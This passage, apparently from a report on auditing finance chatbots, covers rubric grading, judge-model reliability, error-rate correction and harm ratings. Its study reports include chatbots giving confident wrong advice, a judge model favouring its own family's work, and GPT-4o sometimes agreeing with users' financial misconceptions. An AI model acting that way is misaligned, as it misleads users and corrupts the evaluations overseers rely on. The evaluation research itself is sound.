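The best score on the full set of *PRBench* finance tasks in late 2025 was 0.51, which Scale AI, the test's developer, attributes to GPT-5 Pro. The best score on the hardest 300 tasks was 0.39. A 2026 conference version of *PRBench* repeats the 0.39 figure, so it does not cover the stronger models released since.

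On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test of analysts' research tasks, with 65.4%. The questions and marking differ, so that score does not show an improvement on 0.51. PRBench is also an imperfect guide to consumer chatbots, because the user is an expert in 74% of its finance tasks. One sample question is about how a bank can meet its liquidity requirement during a shock to government bond prices.

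To test the grading, two experts and three judge models each marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. The judges' average agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.59, so o4-mini and GPT-4.1 matched the experts about as closely as the experts matched each other. But 0.59 is only moderate agreement, so yes-or-no criteria reduce the room for interpretation but don't remove it.

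Agreement was much closer in *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), where other specialists re-marked 1,127 pairs of answers and criteria in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. They reached 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two graders. One likely reason is how the criteria were worded. A sample finance criterion requires only that the answer say that breaking a particular liquidity policy could hurt a fund's credit rating. But the two studies also differ in their tasks and graders, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

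### Three objections to rubrics

A longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's positive criteria, so a chatbot can gain points by mentioning everything that might be relevant. In PRBench, however, longer answers did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT OSS 120B wrote answers nearly twice as long as the best-scoring ones without coming top, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show how one model's score would change if it wrote more.

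Negative criteria can penalize irrelevant material, but only the digressions that experts foresee. The count of extraneous claims from the previous stage of the audit covers the rest. Because fine-tuning can lengthen answers, the auditor should report average length beside each score. If the fine-tuned chatbot beats its base model only by writing twice as much, rerunning both with a word limit would give a fairer comparison.

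**Rubrics can penalize sound alternatives.** One criterion in the sample rubric for the liquidity question gives 10 points to an answer that names all four listed steps. An answer that names only three, or solves the problem another way, gets none of those points. The criterion also fits poorly with PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing. Another criterion in the same rubric is more flexible and asks for at least two of six tactics.

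Independent experts reviewed PRBench's criteria and agreed that 93.9% were justified. Finance tasks have a median of 16 criteria, so roughly one criterion in each rubric is disputed. A consumer rubric can avoid many such disputes by including the acceptable alternatives from the reference answer. For example, "recommends keeping the extra £5,000 in savings" could become "gives a workable use for the extra £5,000, such as ordinary savings, an investment outside an ISA or paying off debt".

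Rubrics need to be more precise when a question has several correct figures. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, allows more than one way of calculating a financial ratio if the question doesn't specify the method. Each method has its own accepted value, and an answer passes only if it follows one method consistently.

The most serious objection is that good points can offset a dangerous one. Suppose a chatbot meets all four positive criteria in the ISA rubric, then advises the user to borrow on a credit card to fill the allowance. If that advice has a weight of −10, the answer scores (26 − 10)/26, or 0.62. This is higher than the score of the answer that got 0.46, even though following the advice could put the user in debt. PRBench assigns its lowest weights to errors that make an answer "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical",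 but its formula only subtracts points for them.

A larger penalty would not solve this reliably, because experts can always add more positive criteria to a rubric. A *veto criterion* solves the problem by failing any answer that meets it, whatever else the answer contains. Lee and colleagues use a similar approach for matters of judgement, requiring the rubric to list "disqualifying factual errors" as well as acceptable conclusions. All-pass scoring is stricter because it also fails any answer that misses a required point.

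Vetoes should be few and specific, because one wrong "yes" from a grader is enough to reject a good answer. For example, "advises borrowing on a credit card to invest" is easier to mark than "gives harmful advice", which graders may interpret differently. A second expert should confirm every veto. The audit should also report the share of answers vetoed separately from the average score, because a chatbot with a few disastrous answers could otherwise look the same as one whose answers are all mildly incomplete.

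### Cutting the cost of expert rubrics

Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. In ProfBench, each specialist spent about 10 to 20 hours on a task, including time to write the question, write 15 to 60 criteria and mark three answers. Reviewers still flagged 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

FinAutoRubric, which Lee and colleagues released in September 2026, reduces this work by having experts write general guidance once instead of a rubric for every question. Language models draft a bank of reusable criteria for 200 common tasks, and experts screen it. For each new question, the system then works as follows:

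1. A model separates the type of task from the details, such as the company and the period, and looks for a matching task in the bank.
2. A writer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, researches the value that a correct answer should contain. It can use only sources dated up to a fixed cutoff, and it never sees the answers that the rubric will grade.
3. A reviewer model from another company, Claude Opus 5, reopens every source and redoes every calculation.
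4. Ordinary software checks the rubric against fixed rules. For example, the points must total 100, and more than half must go to what the question asked for, not to intermediate steps.
5. If a rubric keeps failing, the system stops and asks a person to step in.

Lee and colleagues compared the results with expert rubrics on 125 questions from three tests of investment research. They counted an expert criterion as matched only if the automatic rubric made the same demand and gave the same expected value:

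| Test | Expert criteria matched | Best rival method | Average gap from the expert rubric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 60.8% | 32.5% | 19.0 points |
| FrontierFinance | 40.7% | 32.9% | 22.2 points |
| Finance Agent v2 | 80.8% | 46.4% | 19.2 points |

The requirement to state the value accounted for most of FinAutoRubric's advantage. The rival methods often produced criteria like "states the correct ISA allowance", which cover the right topic but can't be used to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. When the researchers ignored the values, some rivals matched more criteria than FinAutoRubric did.

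When the same answer was graded with an automatic rubric and an expert one, the two scores differed by about 20 points out of 100 on average. The rankings of answers matched more closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.51 to 0.68. Automatic rubrics may therefore be good enough to show that one chatbot is clearly better than another, but an auditor shouldn't use them unchecked to decide whether a chatbot has reached a pass mark.

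Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the expert rubrics. Three analysts compared the expert and automatic rubrics for 45 of the questions without being told which was which. They preferred the automatic rubric in 107 of 135 judgements and the expert one in 21, with 7 ties. The test wasn't perfectly blind because the two kinds of rubric used different point formats, and the analysts worked in-house. The expert rubrics for three of the 45 questions contained factual errors. One included a claim that revenue at two Intel divisions fell in 2024, when it rose in both.

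The analysts also disagreed about what a rubric should reward. One wanted points for every step of a calculation, so that an answer with a single mistake would still get credit for its correct steps. Another objected that an answer could then earn half the points by stopping halfway, even if it gave the user nothing usable. For consumer advice the second view seems right, since a saver acts on the conclusion and rarely checks the calculation.

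Reviews contributed more than the bank of reusable criteria. On BigFinanceBench, removing the bank lowered the share of matched criteria from 60.8% to 56.0%, while removing the reviews lowered it to 41.9% and widened the gap from the expert scores to 28.5 points. The writer can take up to an hour and the reviewer up to 50 minutes on each question, which is slow but still far less than 10 hours of a specialist's time.

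Lee and colleagues tested investment research, where most questions concern companies and their accounts rather than advice to individuals. A consumer auditor could use such a system to draft rubrics and revise them when a rule changes, but a qualified adviser should approve each one before grading begins. The adviser should check the expected values, weights and vetoes most carefully, because a mistake in any of these affects the grade of every answer to that question.

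## Using a language model as the grader

If an auditor asks both a chatbot and its base model 200 questions, five times each, the audit produces 2,000 answers. Grading each answer on 16 criteria, the median for PRBench's finance tasks, takes 32,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the auditor has to repeat all of them if the chatbot is retrained. Few auditors can pay experts to do that, so many use a judge model for some of the grading.

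In PRBench, two of the three judge models agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Judge models work best for narrow, repetitive checks, such as whether an answer gives the ISA allowance as £20,000, and for tests that a developer reruns after every change. They add little to an audit small enough for experts to mark everything.

### What the judge needs to see

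A judge model has the same weakness as the chatbot it grades. If its training data is out of date, it may reject the current deposit protection limit and accept the old one. The auditor should therefore give it:

- the whole conversation, with any documents the chatbot received
- the reference answer or rubric, including the expected figures and the date on which they hold
- the passages from official sources that support them
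- one claim or criterion to decide
- the option of answering "can't tell".

Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, measured how much a rubric helps a language model grade. They had AI agents build financial models in spreadsheets, a job that took human experts more than 18 hours on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the spreadsheets in two ways: by giving a score from 0 to 100 using general guidance written by someone without financial expertise, and by working through an expert rubric one category at a time. The rubric raised the correlation between Claude's scores and the experts' from 0.204 to 0.627, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

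That is a large improvement, but the human graders' correlation with the lead expert was 0.965. The sample was also small, since experts graded only 10 of the 25 tasks. Building a spreadsheet is also very different from answering a saver's question. Correlation doesn't show whether scores are too high, because a judge that scores every task 20 points above the experts still correlates perfectly with them. Even with the rubric, this judge consistently scored the agents' work too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% over all 25 tasks, while the experts gave it 70.9% on their 10.

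Giving the judge one criterion at a time costs more but makes its decisions easier to check. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead put around 100 criteria into a single prompt to grade financial research reports. Across three runs of the same prompts, 9% of the verdicts changed at least once. Verdicts on the depth of a report's insight changed most often (10%) and those on following instructions least often (7%). The researchers did not repeat the test with one criterion per prompt, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from the long list.

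### Checking claims automatically

A judge can also do some of the claim marking. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, built a system that checks answers about company filings. It finds relevant passages and tables, splits the answer into claims and sorts them into six types, each with its own kind of check:

| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $42.3 billion | Match the figure to a table cell |
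| Temporal | Revenue fell in the third quarter | Compare the dates |
| Entity-attribute | Jane Smith is the finance chief | Match the name and role |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15% in a year | Recalculate the change |
| Regulatory | A particular SEC rule applies | Look up the rule |
| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4% | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

For a computational claim, the system picks a formula from 47 templates, takes the inputs from the filing's tables and accepts the claim if it is within 0.5% of the result. The same check could be used on a savings chatbot. If £10,000 earns 4.5% for a year, the interest is £450, so an answer of £452 would pass and £460 would fail. Answers that state a legal limit would still need to match it exactly.

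Each claim gets one of three verdicts: *supported*, *contradicted* or *unverifiable*, which means that the system found no relevant evidence. The hallucination rate counts both of the last two:

$$\text{HalRate} = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_i c_i} \times 100\%$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of contradicted or unverifiable claims in answer $i$, and $c_i$ is its total number of claims. The labelled ISA answer from the claim-marking stage would score 30%, because official sources contradict one of its ten claims and two others are unverifiable. Counting missing evidence as a fault is reasonable when a filing should contain the answer, but a consumer audit should count contradicted and unverifiable claims separately.

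Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to label training examples, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do the checking at about $0.003 per question. On their test set, this smaller model found 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 91.4%, compared with 76.7% for the general-purpose FActScore method. On 200 examples with independent labels from three financial experts, its F1 score was 90.8%. Its advantage over FActScore was greatest on computational claims, which the tested models got wrong most often.

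FinGround can also rewrite faulty claims. After rewriting, the hallucination rate averaged 4.1% across three sets of questions, 78% lower than GPT-4o's. That result is less useful to an auditor, because an audit has to measure the chatbot's mistakes before anyone repairs them.

The errors that the system misses are a serious problem for personal finance. In a test of 50 claims, Guo and colleagues found that the detector caught only 71.4% of errors where the wrong figure was within 5% of the right one. An ISA allowance misstated as £20,500 would fall in that range. They conclude that people must check every numerical claim where small errors matter. About half the false alarms came from hedged wording such as "approximately" or "may", and a judge with the same fault would penalise a chatbot for being properly cautious. Another 31% came from figures that a company had later restated.

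All of this testing used English-language filings from US companies, not personal advice, and none of the six types covers claims about the user, such as an invented salary. The detector's F1 fell by 3 to 4 points on answers from Llama and Claude models, and the tests did not include models fine-tuned for finance. An auditor can borrow the method, especially using a calculator for derived figures, but shouldn't assume the 91.4% carries over.

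### What agreement among judges is worth

Some auditors use three judges from different developers and take the majority verdict. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *FAITH*. They took 1,124 figures from the annual reports of nine companies and asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a reader could work out each figure from the rest of the report. At least two financial experts answered the same question for each figure, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

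| Models' verdicts | Cases | Majority matched the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Three "no" | 627 | 626 (99.8%) |
| Three "yes" | 287 | 276 (96.2%) |
| Two "no", one "yes" | 175 | 164 (93.7%) |
| Two "yes", one "no" | 35 | 12 (34.3%) |

When the models voted two to one for "yes", they were wrong about twice as often as they were right. The models split on 210 cases (19%), which contained 34 of the 46 mistakes that majority voting would have made. Sending only those cases to a person would have removed about three-quarters of the mistakes. These percentages may not apply to grading advice, because the task was much simpler and most of the right answers were "no". Still, a narrow majority in favour of an answer should not be enough to pass it.

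FinResearchBench II is closer to an audit, because its judges decided whether reports met written criteria. Luan and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro with three analysts, who each had about 10 years' experience, on 4,052 decisions. When the models all agreed with each other and the analysts did too, the two panels gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time. Across all decisions, the panels' majority verdicts matched 90.42% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

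The higher figure leaves out the cases that the analysts found debatable. The analysts disagreed among themselves on 569 (17%) of the 3,436 decisions on which the models were unanimous. A criterion may therefore be ambiguous even when all three models agree, since they may resolve the ambiguity in the same way, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

Models have done worse when they had only a labelling guide. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave six models the instructions that human experts had used to label text in finance, law and biomedicine. One finance task was to identify the relationship between two names in a company document, and the other was to decide whether a sentence about monetary policy pointed to higher or lower interest rates. The best model matched the experts on 73% and 74% of the examples. Prompting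 models to reason step by step helped little and sometimes lowered their accuracy. These models are now old, so a current judge would probably do better.

In their discussion experiment, three models saw each other's labels and reasons and could then revise their own. Accuracy improved and agreement became almost perfect, but the group still sometimes settled on a wrong label when one member had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, right or wrong, while the other models changed theirs more readily. Model judges, like human annotators, should therefore label separately, and the auditor should keep those first labels.

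### Biases to test for

**Judges may favour their own model family.** Krumdick and colleagues left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one comparison because they saw evidence that it favoured its own work. As judge, it gave itself 84.0% and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 83.0%. No expert graded Sonnet's spreadsheets, so the size of the bias is unknown. Luan and colleagues found no clear sign of self-preference when they removed each judge in turn. Gemini's research product stayed in third place without the Gemini judge, and ChatGPT's fell one place without the GPT judge, but it had been almost tied with the next product. But their benchmark used only criteria on which all the judges agreed, so a single biased judge had little influence.

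The judge for a fine-tuned chatbot should come from a different family from the base model and differ from any model that wrote the training answers, because the chatbot will have learned that model's style. Hiding the chatbots' names from the judge doesn't solve this problem. In *Fund2Persona* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 Mini compared conversations with different AI investment advisers without being told which was which, but it had also written the adviser profiles it was judging.

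Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an answer's length and style can sway the judge's verdict. The auditor can check for this by comparing the judge's mistakes on long and short answers that experts have also graded. If the judge misses one error in ten in short answers but three in ten in long ones, a wordier chatbot will look safer than it is.

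When comparing two answers, some judges favour whichever comes first or last, so the auditor should run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. Grading each answer separately against the reference avoids this problem, though the order of the criteria can still affect the grade if the judge is given several at once.

### Correcting the judge's error rate

Even an unbiased judge makes mistakes, so the share of answers it flags is not the chatbot's error rate. The auditor can correct for this by measuring the judge against experts:

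1. Draw a random sample from all the answers, including those the judge passed. A sample of flagged answers alone can't show what the judge missed.
2. Have experts grade the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model wrote each answer.
3. Calculate the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of faulty answers that it flagged, and its *specificity*, the share of sound answers that it passed.
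4. Use both figures to correct the flagged rate.

Suppose experts grade 200 answers and find 20 faulty. The judge flagged 16 of those, so its sensitivity is 0.80. It passed 171 of the 180 sound answers, so its specificity is 0.95. It then grades another 1,000 answers and flags 120 of them, or 12%. Lee and colleagues use a correction that dates from medical screening in the 1970s. Written for faulty answers, it is

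$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} \approx 9.3\%$$

About 93 of the 1,000 answers are therefore faulty. The judge catches roughly 75 of them, misses the other 18 or 19, and wrongly flags about 45 sound answers, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms. At these error rates, the judge overstates the error rate of any chatbot that is wrong less than 20% of the time and understates it for any chatbot that is wrong more often.

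The correction requires the judge to be equally accurate on the 200 answers and the other 1,000, though the two sets can have different error rates. The judge's accuracy may differ between the fine-tuned chatbot and its base model, so each needs its own expert-graded sample. The auditor should also repeat the check whenever the judge's developer releases an update.

The judge's sensitivity is estimated from only 20 faulty answers, so it is very uncertain. The formula by Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% for the corrected error rate, a width of 11 points. The experts' 200 grades alone give an error rate of 10% with an interval about 8 points wide, so in this example the auditor would have got a more precise estimate without the judge.

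Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when a judge model reduces the number of human grades needed for a given precision. They had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions without seeing the correct answers. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved any human grading, even if the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human grades as having people mark the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted almost every answer would also have looked accurate.

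A judge with a good reference answer should do better. Under the formula by Choi and colleagues, the judge in the example needs about 16% more human grades than direct marking. If its sensitivity rose to 0.90 and its specificity to 0.98, it would need less than half as many. The auditor can also get more from the same expert grades by using them both to check the judge and as direct evidence of the error rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small expert-graded sample and a large judge-graded one in a single estimate.

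The same arithmetic applies to a pass mark. If a bank will accept faults in at most 5% of answers, the matching limit for flagged answers, by the method in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), is

$$(1 - 0.95) + (0.80 + 0.95 - 1) \times 0.05 = 8.75\%$$

This judge wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, so a bank that required it to flag no more than 5% of all answers would in effect be requiring a chatbot with no faults.

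### Answers that need a person

A corrected rate describes the whole set of answers but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. The auditor should always send some answers to an expert:

- any answer on which the judges disagree, or on which one judge changes its verdict when asked again
- any answer that a judge marks "can't tell", or that takes a sensible approach the reference doesn't cover
- any answer that a judge says meets a veto criterion
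- any answer with a figure the user would act on, such as a tax rate, an allowance, a penalty or a deadline, even if the judge passed it
- any answer about a rule that changed recently
- any question that the base model got right and the fine-tuned chatbot apparently got wrong.

In a finance audit, the rule about figures alone may cover most of the answers. The expert can check those answers faster because the judge can show the figure beside the official source. For the other answers, the expert should reach a verdict before seeing the judge's.

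The auditor then counts the experts' verdicts directly and applies the correction only to answers that the judge graded alone. The judge's sensitivity and specificity must be estimated from such answers, because if it grades only the easy cases, its accuracy on the difficult ones is no longer relevant.

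## Rating the harm a confident mistake can do

When Which? asked whether travellers need insurance, ChatGPT said it is mandatory for visits to the Schengen countries, Europe's border-free zone. That is false for UK residents, who don't need a visa, but a tourist who believed it would just buy a policy they probably wanted anyway. In the later Which? test that Rowe discusses, ChatGPT and Gemini said insurers ask about the past few months of a traveller's medical history, but British insurers ask about years. A traveller who believed that could leave last year's heart operation off the form and end up paying a foreign hospital bill. Annotators would label both claims as factual errors, so experts need to rate the harm separately.

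### Four questions about each fault

Experts first write down what a user who believed the answer would do next. If the user would do nothing differently, the mistake is minor, however wrong the claim is. Otherwise, the rating depends on how much money is at stake, whether the user can undo the action, whether they would notice the mistake, and how firmly the chatbot stated it.

The money at stake depends on the direction of a mistake as well as its size. When ChatGPT gave the old £85,000 limit on deposit protection instead of £120,000, a saver with £110,000 might have moved some money to a second bank unnecessarily. An answer that overstated the limit by the same amount could leave £35,000 unprotected if the bank failed. Bank failures are rare, so experts should record the likelihood of a loss as well as its size. A loss of £300 also matters more to someone in debt than to someone with large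 savings, so a debt charity should set lower thresholds than a wealth manager.

Some steps are easier to reverse than others. A saver who picks a poor instant-access account can move the money within days, but a saver who hasn't used their ISA allowance by 5 April loses it.

Users can spot some faults themselves. Someone who earns £28,000 will notice an answer that begins "On your salary of £50,000", but they can't check an invented tax rule the same way. Sometimes another party catches the mistake. A provider would probably refuse £25,000 paid into one ISA, but if the user splits the money between two providers, each may see nothing wrong with a £12,500 payment.

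A hedged mistake is usually less dangerous than a confident one, but a hedge should lower the harm rating only if it expresses doubt about the specific claim. A general disclaimer on every answer doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong.

The most severe mistakes can cost a user more than most people could easily replace. Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, mentions pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have triggered a £17,500 tax charge. A four-level scale could look like this:

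| Level | Likely result if the user acts on the answer | Example, stated firmly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Nothing beyond a little lost time | "The £20,000 ISA limit dates from 2018." (It dates from April 2017.) |
| 2. Limited | A small loss, or a larger one that the user would probably notice and recover | "Your ISA allowance is £25,000." |
| 3. Serious | A loss of hundreds of pounds, or of a valuable tax benefit, that the user would notice too late | "You can carry unused ISA allowance into next year." |
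| 4. Severe | A loss of thousands of pounds, a home or vital insurance cover, with little chance of recovery | Pension advice that triggers a five-figure tax charge |

Experts lower the level by one if the answer expresses doubt about the claim and tells the user where to check it. For example, "I think you can carry unused allowance forward, but check with HMRC before April" would drop from level 3 to level 2.

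Any of the five faults can be rated at any level. The invented tax band in the labelled ISA answer is level 1, because the user would spot it and none of the advice depends on it. Leaving out an early withdrawal penalty could be level 3 even if every sentence in the answer is true.

Two experts should rate each fault separately, without knowing which model wrote the answer. When they disagree, it is often because they pictured different users, and writing down which user they mean fixes this. The levels are ranks rather than amounts. Two level 1 faults don't add up to a level 2, and no number of them equals a fault that makes someone lose their home, so averaging the levels makes little sense.

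### High scores and harmful answers

The answer about Schengen countries came from a test that Which? ran in September 2025. MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025) gives the test's publication date as 18 November. Researchers put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, and reset a virtual computer between runs so that earlier searches couldn't affect the answers. Experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, including whether the answer carried clear warnings. Perplexity came top with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%.

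Those totals are a poor guide to which tool would cost a saver money. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the false £25,000 ISA allowance, and Which? warned that their advice could lead someone to pay in too much and break HMRC's rules. Meta AI, which scored lowest, corrected the figure and suggested what to do with the extra £5,000.

Perplexity also corrected the allowance. But when the researchers asked how to check a tax code and claim a refund, Perplexity and ChatGPT linked to paid tax-refund companies alongside HMRC's free service. Which? describes these companies as notorious for high fees and spurious charges, and has heard of some submitting fraudulent claims. Such a link may contain no false statement, so an annotator could label it extraneous. Its severity is at least level 2, and level 3 or higher if a fraudulent claim leaves the taxpayer owing money to HMRC.

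Only some of the 40 questions concerned money, and the companies have since updated their tools, so the test is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### What people do with poor advice

Rating a mistake's severity means assuming that users act on what they read. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. Each participant played an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends or a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies. A chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks in separate conversations.

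Participants then ranked the stocks, and the researchers compared each ranking with one based on an expert's scores. They used Spearman's rho, which for four stocks without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{10}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the participant's rank and the expert's rank for stock $i$. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Swapping the expert's first and second choices gives 0.8.

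The researchers recruited 64 people at a university and kept data from 60. About half compared a chatbot that ignored the investor's preferences with one that used them. The rest compared two personalised chatbots, one told to be extroverted and the other told to be conscientious.

| Chatbot | Average rho | Captured most preferences | Captured half or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
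| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

When a chatbot misunderstood the investor, participants' rankings tended to correlate negatively with the expert's. One cause was that the model sometimes overrode what the participant had told it, which an auditor would mark as hallucinated context. But some participants also confused basic terms, such as growth stocks and value stocks, and would probably have ranked the stocks badly with any adviser. Hallucinated context may therefore explain only part of the negative scores.

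Participants hardly noticed the difference in quality. They gave the personalised and non-personalised chatbots the same average score for knowledge of the stocks, 5.69 out of 7. They were also more willing to use the extroverted chatbot than the conscientious one (5.46 against 4.89), although their rankings were worse after talking to the extroverted one.

The evidence that people trusted the worse adviser more is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Emotional trust was clearly higher for the extroverted chatbot only among participants whose preferences both chatbots had captured (5.24 against 4.71). Among all participants, the scores were 5.15 and 5.04, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Takayanagi and colleagues also report no significance test for the difference between the two chatbots' average rhos (0.12 and 0.26).

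The extroverted chatbot used more positive words and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain language. Seven of the 31 participants in that half of the study described the extroverted chatbot as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as less confident. Firmness is therefore worth counting in the severity rating, since a cautious tone may put users off the better advice.

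People can also choose badly when a chatbot's answers contain no mistakes. In an experiment at the FCA, Ahmed and colleagues asked 9,305 UK adults to choose one of four types of savings account for a fictional saver. The saver could save £200 a month, didn't need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate, so the right choice was a regular saver account. One group could read a human-written Q&A page, another had the page and a chatbot, and the third had only the chatbot.

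With the page alone, 49% of people chose correctly. Adding the chatbot made no significant difference, but with the chatbot alone, the share fell by 12 points to about 37%. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because only 40% of those who opened it and clicked at least one follow-up question chose correctly.

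Understanding fell much less. On questions about savings accounts, the chatbot-only group averaged 2 points below the page group's 85%. People in both chatbot groups were more likely to say they would use a chatbot for financial decisions in future.

The chatbot in this study followed a script with three fixed follow-up questions, and the researchers had checked its answers in advance, so the study didn't test wrong advice or free conversation. The researchers suspect that large blocks of text made the guidance harder to use. If so, putting a vital condition in the middle of a long paragraph could do nearly as much harm as omitting it, although annotators would count it as present.

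Neither experiment gave people a false tax rule to see whether they would follow it. An auditor can partly fill that gap by showing a few typical users the faulty answers and asking what they would do next.

Surveys that ask people how much money they have lost through AI advice are a poor way to rate the harm. People can report only the losses they noticed, and few know how they would have done without the chatbot. An auditor who cites such a survey should say who paid for it, because a company that sells advice from human advisers may benefit from a large figure.

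In September 2025, the research firm Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults for Which?, and 17% said they relied on AI for financial advice. An FCA survey covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, according to Panayi in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media*. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 38% of them thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI, yet 86% saw the need to check its sources. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% agreed with both statements, so saying that AI's sources need checking is weak evidence that a person checks them.

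### Measuring how often a chatbot guesses

An auditor can measure a chatbot's confidence by what it does when it doesn't know the answer. If it gives W wrong answers and declines to answer A questions, then

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{W}{W + A}$$

Fine-tuning can change this rate, so an auditor should measure it for both the finance chatbot and its base model.

A low guessing rate doesn't guarantee fewer false answers. Suppose one chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 100, giving 60 wrong answers. A second chatbot answers 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 12% of the other 600, giving 72. The auditor should report both the guessing rate and the share of all answers that are wrong.

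The marking scheme also has to make it worthwhile for a chatbot to admit ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point and both "I don't know" and a wrong answer earn 0, guessing can only help. The auditor can instead subtract k points for a wrong answer. A chatbot with probability p of being right then gains from answering only if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With k = 1, a chatbot should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with k = 9, when it is more than 90% likely. Experts can set k for each question by the severity of the most plausible mistake, so that a chatbot must be more likely to be right to answer a question about pension tax than one about the history of ISAs.

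Annotators still record "I don't know" as an omission, but it is *warranted* if the chatbot gets the question wrong or contradicts itself when asked repeatedly, or if the law is unsettled. A warranted refusal scores 0 points, and the omission is usually level 1 if the chatbot tells the user where to find the answer. If the chatbot answers correctly nine times out of ten and declines once, that refusal is unwarranted, and experts should rate it by what the user lost by not getting an answer.

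A chatbot that asks for missing information should get full credit if the reference answer lists that information under "facts to ask for". The auditor should then supply the information and grade the next reply, because otherwise a chatbot could pass just by asking questions.

### When the advice helps

An audit that counts only mistakes can make a useful chatbot look harmful. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's advice for their whole lives. Every simulated year, they updated prompts from their survey with each invented person's age, income and savings, fed the prompts to the model, and turned its advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation included job losses, taxes and uncertain investment returns.

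The advice would have moved most people closer to what standard economic theory recommends. Nearly everyone in the simulation had saved more than $10,000 by age 30, while many real respondents had saved little at any age. Nearly everyone also invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and held a smaller share in stocks as they aged past 45. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

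The advice also had weaknesses. It relied on round numbers and simple rules, let portfolios drift as markets moved, and told people who lost a job to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid doing so. The researchers' more detailed prompt reduced some of these problems but didn't improve rebalancing. The simulation also assumes that people follow the model's recommendations. It uses only the recommended amounts, so a false statement about a tax rule would count against the model only if it changed those amounts.

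Chatbots can also correct users' mistaken beliefs. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people talk with a language model about a financial misconception they held. On a scale from −100 to 100, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement the same person had discussed. The change was still there 10 days later, though on average people ended up unsure about the misconception rather than rejecting it.

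This worked only when the model had instructions to correct the misconception. In a second experiment, a model with those instructions reduced belief by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did. A model with instructions only to discuss the misconception did no better than the unrelated task, and 27.6% of the people who talked to it became more convinced, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. One likely reason is that GPT-4o sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed with the same misconception when the researchers repeated it.

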